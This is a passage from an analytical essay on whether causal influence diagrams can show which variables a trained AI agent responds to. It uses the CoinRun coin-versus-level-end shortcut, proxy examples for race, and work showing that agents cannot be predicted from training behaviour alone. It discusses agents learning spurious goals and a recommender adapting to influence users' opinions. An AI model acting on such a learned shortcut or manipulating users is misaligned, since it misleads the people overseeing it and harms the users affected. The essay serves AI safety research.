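Training could return any of 4 policies when there are two cues, 64 when there are three and 16,384 when there are four. A designer who had listed only two of the four cues would be choosing among 4 of those 16,384 policies.

The diagram with separate links also assumes that the agent sees the coin perfectly. Suppose fog sometimes hides the coin, so that the agent's best reading of its position is right in 95% of levels, while the end matches the coin in 99%. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, then when the reading and the end disagree, the end is right about five times as often as the reading. The only optimal policy is therefore to follow the end, which is the shortcut. The end now has a response incentive and the coin has none, so a small loss of visibility has reversed the result.

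Drawing a node for every pixel does not help either. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours contains 12,288 numbers, and to decide which are nonrequisite, the designer would have to know which patches of the picture are correlated with the coin's position. Researchers used the horse photographs for almost a decade without noticing that kind of correlation in the lower left corner.

The modeller's choice of variables also affects results on a related problem. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) developed a method that uses experiments to work out which variables in a system are decisions and which are utilities. They point out that if the modeller leaves out the true utility, the method instead labels the variables that directly influence it as utilities.

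*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a more basic criticism of the same method, that its results depend on how the modeller draws the system. The method uses extra variables that set how each ordinary variable depends on its causes. In one example, the method finds an agent when the model includes these variables but not when the model omits them, although the two models are essentially the same.

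### The argument in steps

Together, these points form an argument that is original as a whole. Its second premise comes from the work on influence diagrams, and the experiments on shortcuts support the third and fourth.

1. An information link records a designer's view that a decision can depend on a variable. It is not a measurement of the trained system.
2. If a correct diagram rules out a response incentive on a variable, at least one optimal policy ignores that variable.
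3. Training may return a different policy, either another optimal one or one that falls slightly short. Which one it returns depends on things the diagram omits, such as the strength and simplicity of each cue and the random starting weights.
4. The input usually carries variables that the designer has not listed. A diagram with one node for the whole input rules out none of them, and a diagram with separate nodes is only as reliable as the list.
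5. Therefore, a diagram alone cannot establish which variables a trained system responds to. Such a claim needs a test beyond the diagram.

The diagrams are still useful for judging a way of training before anyone has trained a model, which is the purpose Carey and colleagues emphasise. If a diagram shows that every accurate predictor has to respond to race, a developer can change the inputs or the objective at the start. A diagram can also suggest tests. In the coin task, it shows that the end and the coin have a common cause, so a tester should separate them.

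### When the diagram is wrong

A defender of the diagrams could answer that the theorems have not failed in any of these cases. If an agent follows a watermark that the diagram omits, the diagram is incorrect. The researchers acknowledge this risk. *Agent Incentives* mentions unanticipated correlations, and Everitt and colleagues list the need to know the diagram as a limitation of their method. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) notes that the causal structure a learning algorithm optimises may differ from the true structure of the process that generates its data.

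Even specialists can disagree about what a diagram means. *Agent Incentives* proposes a recommendation system that would have no incentive to manipulate its users' opinions, because it is scored on clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on the data used to build the user model. Developers commonly fit such models to past clicks, which already reflect how people change after seeing recommended content. The system would then adapt to how its recommendations influence people, even though the diagram looks the same.

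Kenton and colleagues write that their example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". They propose trusting the analysis only when the rules governing the non-decision variables do not adapt to one another. The example concerns incentives to control a variable rather than respond to one, but both kinds of analysis depend on reading the graph's arrows correctly.

They also discuss how to diagram the actor and the critic, the two parts of the CoinRun agents. One apparently reasonable diagram treats only the critic as an agent, but this implies that the system is not trying to influence its reward, which is plainly false. The correct diagram treats the actor and the critic as two agents with different utilities.

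The defence is right about the theorems. But attributing the failure to the designer's list means accepting the fourth premise. The defence also doesn't account for the coin task, where the diagram is complete and correct and an optimal agent may still follow the end of the level.

### When the training data are varied

If two cues always agree, a designer can make them disagree in some cases. In the coin task, an agent that follows the end loses 0.01 on average when the generator places 2% of the coins independently. It loses 0.5 when the generator places all of them independently, which is no better than guessing. The designer can therefore make the loss from this particular mistake large enough that even a mediocre agent will avoid it. In CoinRun itself, placing 2% of the coins independently was enough to improve the agents considerably.

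A designer has to separate the coin from each spurious cue individually. Suppose the level generator also draws a small mark on whichever side has the coin. The mark moves with the coin, so an agent that follows the mark still scores 1 in every level, however varied the levels are. To separate the two, the designer has to know that the mark exists.

A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) seems to offer more general hope. It applies to an agent that does well under a large set of changes to its environment and knows each time what has changed. With rare exceptions, the policies of such an agent contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its utility. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent falls short of optimal by a small amount δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ.

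The set of changes has to be very large, covering interventions on every variable in the environment. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the score by changing the environment. This holds for classification and for the one-move coin task, but not for CoinRun. Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended to tasks like CoinRun.

The theorem shows that a robust agent must have learned a causal model, but it doesn't show that varied training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt say that an agent with an incentive to learn a causal model may still be unable to learn one from a simple reward signal. An agent cannot learn the causal model if the training data do not determine it. For instance, data on features and labels from a single source generally cannot show whether the labels cause the features or the reverse, and the right way to adapt to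 new conditions depends on which is true. Similarly, levels in which the coin is always at the end cannot show whether the coin or the end earns the reward.

The proof reconstructs the causal model from the points at which the agent's policy switches as many different changes are made. In practice, finding those points would be a very thorough test of the agent.

### When the input is small

A designer can also enforce the list by restricting what the program receives. If it receives only three numbers, the designer knows exactly what it observes. Masking part of a picture is similar, as when researchers covered the scoreboard in *Sonic*. Both methods work because a system cannot respond to a variable that leaves no trace in its input.

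A designer can know everything a system receives as input and still not know which parts it uses. In the coin task, the agent receives only two pieces of information, both on the designer's list, yet training could produce any of four policies.

The guarantee also fails for any variable that the remaining inputs reveal indirectly. *Agent Incentives* illustrates this with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades and does not want the model to treat them differently by race. The model receives each applicant's high school but not their race. In the diagram, race influences which high school someone attends, and the school influences their education and therefore their grades. A path also leads from race through the high school to the predicted grade, so the model can have a response incentive on race without observing it. Withholding the high school from the model removes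 that path.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose two racial groups of equal size attend two schools. School A takes 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and the rest go to school B. The average grade is 70 at school A and 60 at school B, regardless of race. The table shows the average grade that the most accurate model would predict for each group, depending on the model's inputs.

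| Inputs | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and school | 68 | 62 | 6 |
| School only | 68 | 62 | 6 |
| Race only | 68 | 62 | 6 |
| Neither | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Postcode only | 66.9 | 63.1 | 3.8 |

Dropping race from the first model changes nothing, because the school already contains all the information about race that helps predict grades. Dropping the school instead makes race useful for prediction again. The gap disappears only when the model has neither, and then it predicts 65 for everyone.

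The last row assumes that a postcode indicates the right school for 90% of applicants, in both groups and at both schools. Including the postcode restores almost two thirds of the gap. A designer who had left the postcode out of the diagram would have concluded that removing the school was enough, which is correct for that diagram.

In the accident example of Carey and colleagues, the driver's address has the same role as the school. They warn that the lack of an incentive on a variable is "only practically meaningful" if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues call a formal understanding of proxies an important open question.

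Even a correct list of a system's inputs does not show what the system uses them for. Everitt and colleagues compare two imaginary universities that both consider which department an applicant has chosen. One uses this to fill each department with the right number of students, while the other uses it to infer gender because it wants to admit fewer women. The diagrams of the two universities have the same information links and differ only in their objectives. A developer normally knows the objective used in training, but a system that has learned a shortcut may behave as if it had a different one.

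For pictures, sound and text, a designer can rarely limit a system to a short list of observations. For example, nobody knows which part of a chest X-ray to mask in order to hide a patient's race.

### When the system is very capable

The theorems describe optimal policies, so they might describe systems more accurately as those systems improve. Everitt and colleagues make a version of this argument for their theorems. They admit that perfect rationality is "almost always unrealistic" but regard it as an important limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent. Carey and colleagues likewise write that their analysis relies on the agent being sufficiently capable of attaining utility.

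Greater capability helps in the coin task with 2% random placement, because a more capable agent would be less likely to stop improving at a score of 0.99, and only following the coin scores 1. When the coin is always at the end of the level, all four policies already get the best possible score, so improving training performance can't favour one over another. In the foggy version, a more capable agent follows the end of the level more consistently, because that is the optimal policy.

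The argument also conflates the training process with the network it produces. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers, had they known, would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished network, whose weights are fixed, generally does not. An incentive is therefore better evidence of what retraining would produce than of how an existing network will react when someone moves the coin.

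In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent always chooses what is best according to its model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the training environment. They show that, under these assumptions, an observer may be unable to infer anything about the agent's decisions in other environments.

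In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. The designers then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Bellot and colleagues give two models of the world that predict exactly the same results in training. The chances of a good outcome, calculated from their formulas, are:

| Conditions | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
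|---|---|---|
| Training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would keep giving treatment 1, and an AI with the second would switch to treatment 0. Both perform perfectly in training, so no amount of data on their training behaviour could distinguish them.

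Bellot and colleagues also calculate how far the training data narrow the possibilities. In this example, the advantage that the AI assigns to treatment 1 could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the AI could prefer either treatment. Their formulas imply that this range is 2(1 − *p*) wide, where *p* is the share of training patients whose blood pressure already had the value that the drug produces, if that share is the same under both treatments. Here *p* is 40% and the range is 1.2 wide. If *p* were 95%, the range would be only 0.1 wide, and the data would usually settle which treatment the AI prefers. An observer can therefore predict an optimal agent well in conditions that were common in training. In conditions that were rare or absent, such as a level with the coin far from the end, the observer has to see what the agent does.
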